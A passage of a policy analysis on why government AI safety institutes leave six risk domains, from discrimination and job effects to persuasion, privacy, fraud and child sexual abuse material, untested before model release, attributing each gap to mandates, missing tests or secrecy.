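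A risk may have no public tester before release because a mandate excludes it or because an agreement with a developer doesn't allow the test. Evaluators may have no accepted test for the harm, or the harm may be easier to examine once people use the product. Officials may also be testing in secret. For each of the six domains, the table gives the cause that best fits the public evidence.

| Domain | Most likely cause | Confidence |
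|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Excluded by mandate | High |
| Effects on jobs | Better examined in use | High |
| Emotional dependence | Better examined in use | Medium |
| Political persuasion | No accepted test that is quick enough | Medium |
| Privacy | Excluded by mandate | Low |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse material | No accepted test | Low |

Discrimination is the clearest example of a risk that goes untested because it falls outside the mandate, since a cheap and quick test already exists. A new mandate might not fill the gap, because AISI published no such test of an unreleased model even when bias was within its scope. Ministers would probably have to request a discrimination test specifically.

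Effects on jobs are different because the harm depends largely on employers. A tester can measure how well a new model does an accountant's tasks, but not whether firms will dismiss their accountants, hire fewer trainees or take on more clients. Labour statisticians can count the jobs later. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute advises evaluators with limited time to ask first what decision a result would change. A developer is unlikely to cancel a release because its model is good at accounting. The result might still help a government plan retraining, so there is reason to measure these skills early, but not necessarily before release.

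Emotional dependence also appears mainly after people start using a model, but the case for waiting until then to test is weaker, because a tester can quickly measure a new model's warmth. The lack of testing before release is therefore partly a choice. Singapore's institute has written about how to test whole AI systems in conditions like those of real use, and a companion app would need this kind of test. In the United States, the institute's mandate would exclude such testing anyway.

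Persuasion is hard to test quickly, because the best experiments need many volunteers. A tester could ask another model to rate how persuasive an argument is, but the judges in the joint exercise were unreliable, so its ratings might be too. The European Commission's contract for manipulation tests suggests that the Commission did not think existing tests were good enough. The main alternative explanation is that one or both institutes already test for persuasion in secret.

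Privacy is harder to assign. Neither institute's current mandate mentions it, and the governments may be leaving it to the agencies that enforce data protection and consumer law. But nobody has told AISI to avoid the subject, and parts of it overlap with security, such as the password theft in CAISI's hijacking tests. The exercise on leaked information shows that evaluators can write privacy tasks, but the errors in judging them could equally explain why no institute runs such a test before a model is released.

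The most surprising gaps are fraud and child sexual abuse material, because AISI's mandate covers both. AISI may already use its fraud method on new models without announcing it. But the joint exercise suggests that evaluators are still working out how to judge an agent's behaviour in fraud tasks, so the table lists the cause as the lack of an accepted test.

Making sexual images of children is a crime, so a tester generally needs legal permission to check whether a model will produce them. UK AISI says it works with other parts of government and outside experts to prevent people from making and spreading these images. Some of this work may involve checking unreleased models, and officials would have good reason not to publish the details.

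The table does not list the developers' agreements as a cause of any of the six gaps, because the testing terms are not public. The agreements could still be the main obstacle in several domains.

Secrecy probably explains some individual blanks better than a whole empty row. The American institute could plausibly have tested for loss of control and the British one for nuclear risk, and each government would have reasons to hide those tests. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about what they test for and how, but withhold sensitive material such as weapons questions and ways around safeguards. If AISI and CAISI followed that rule, they would say which of these tests they had run.
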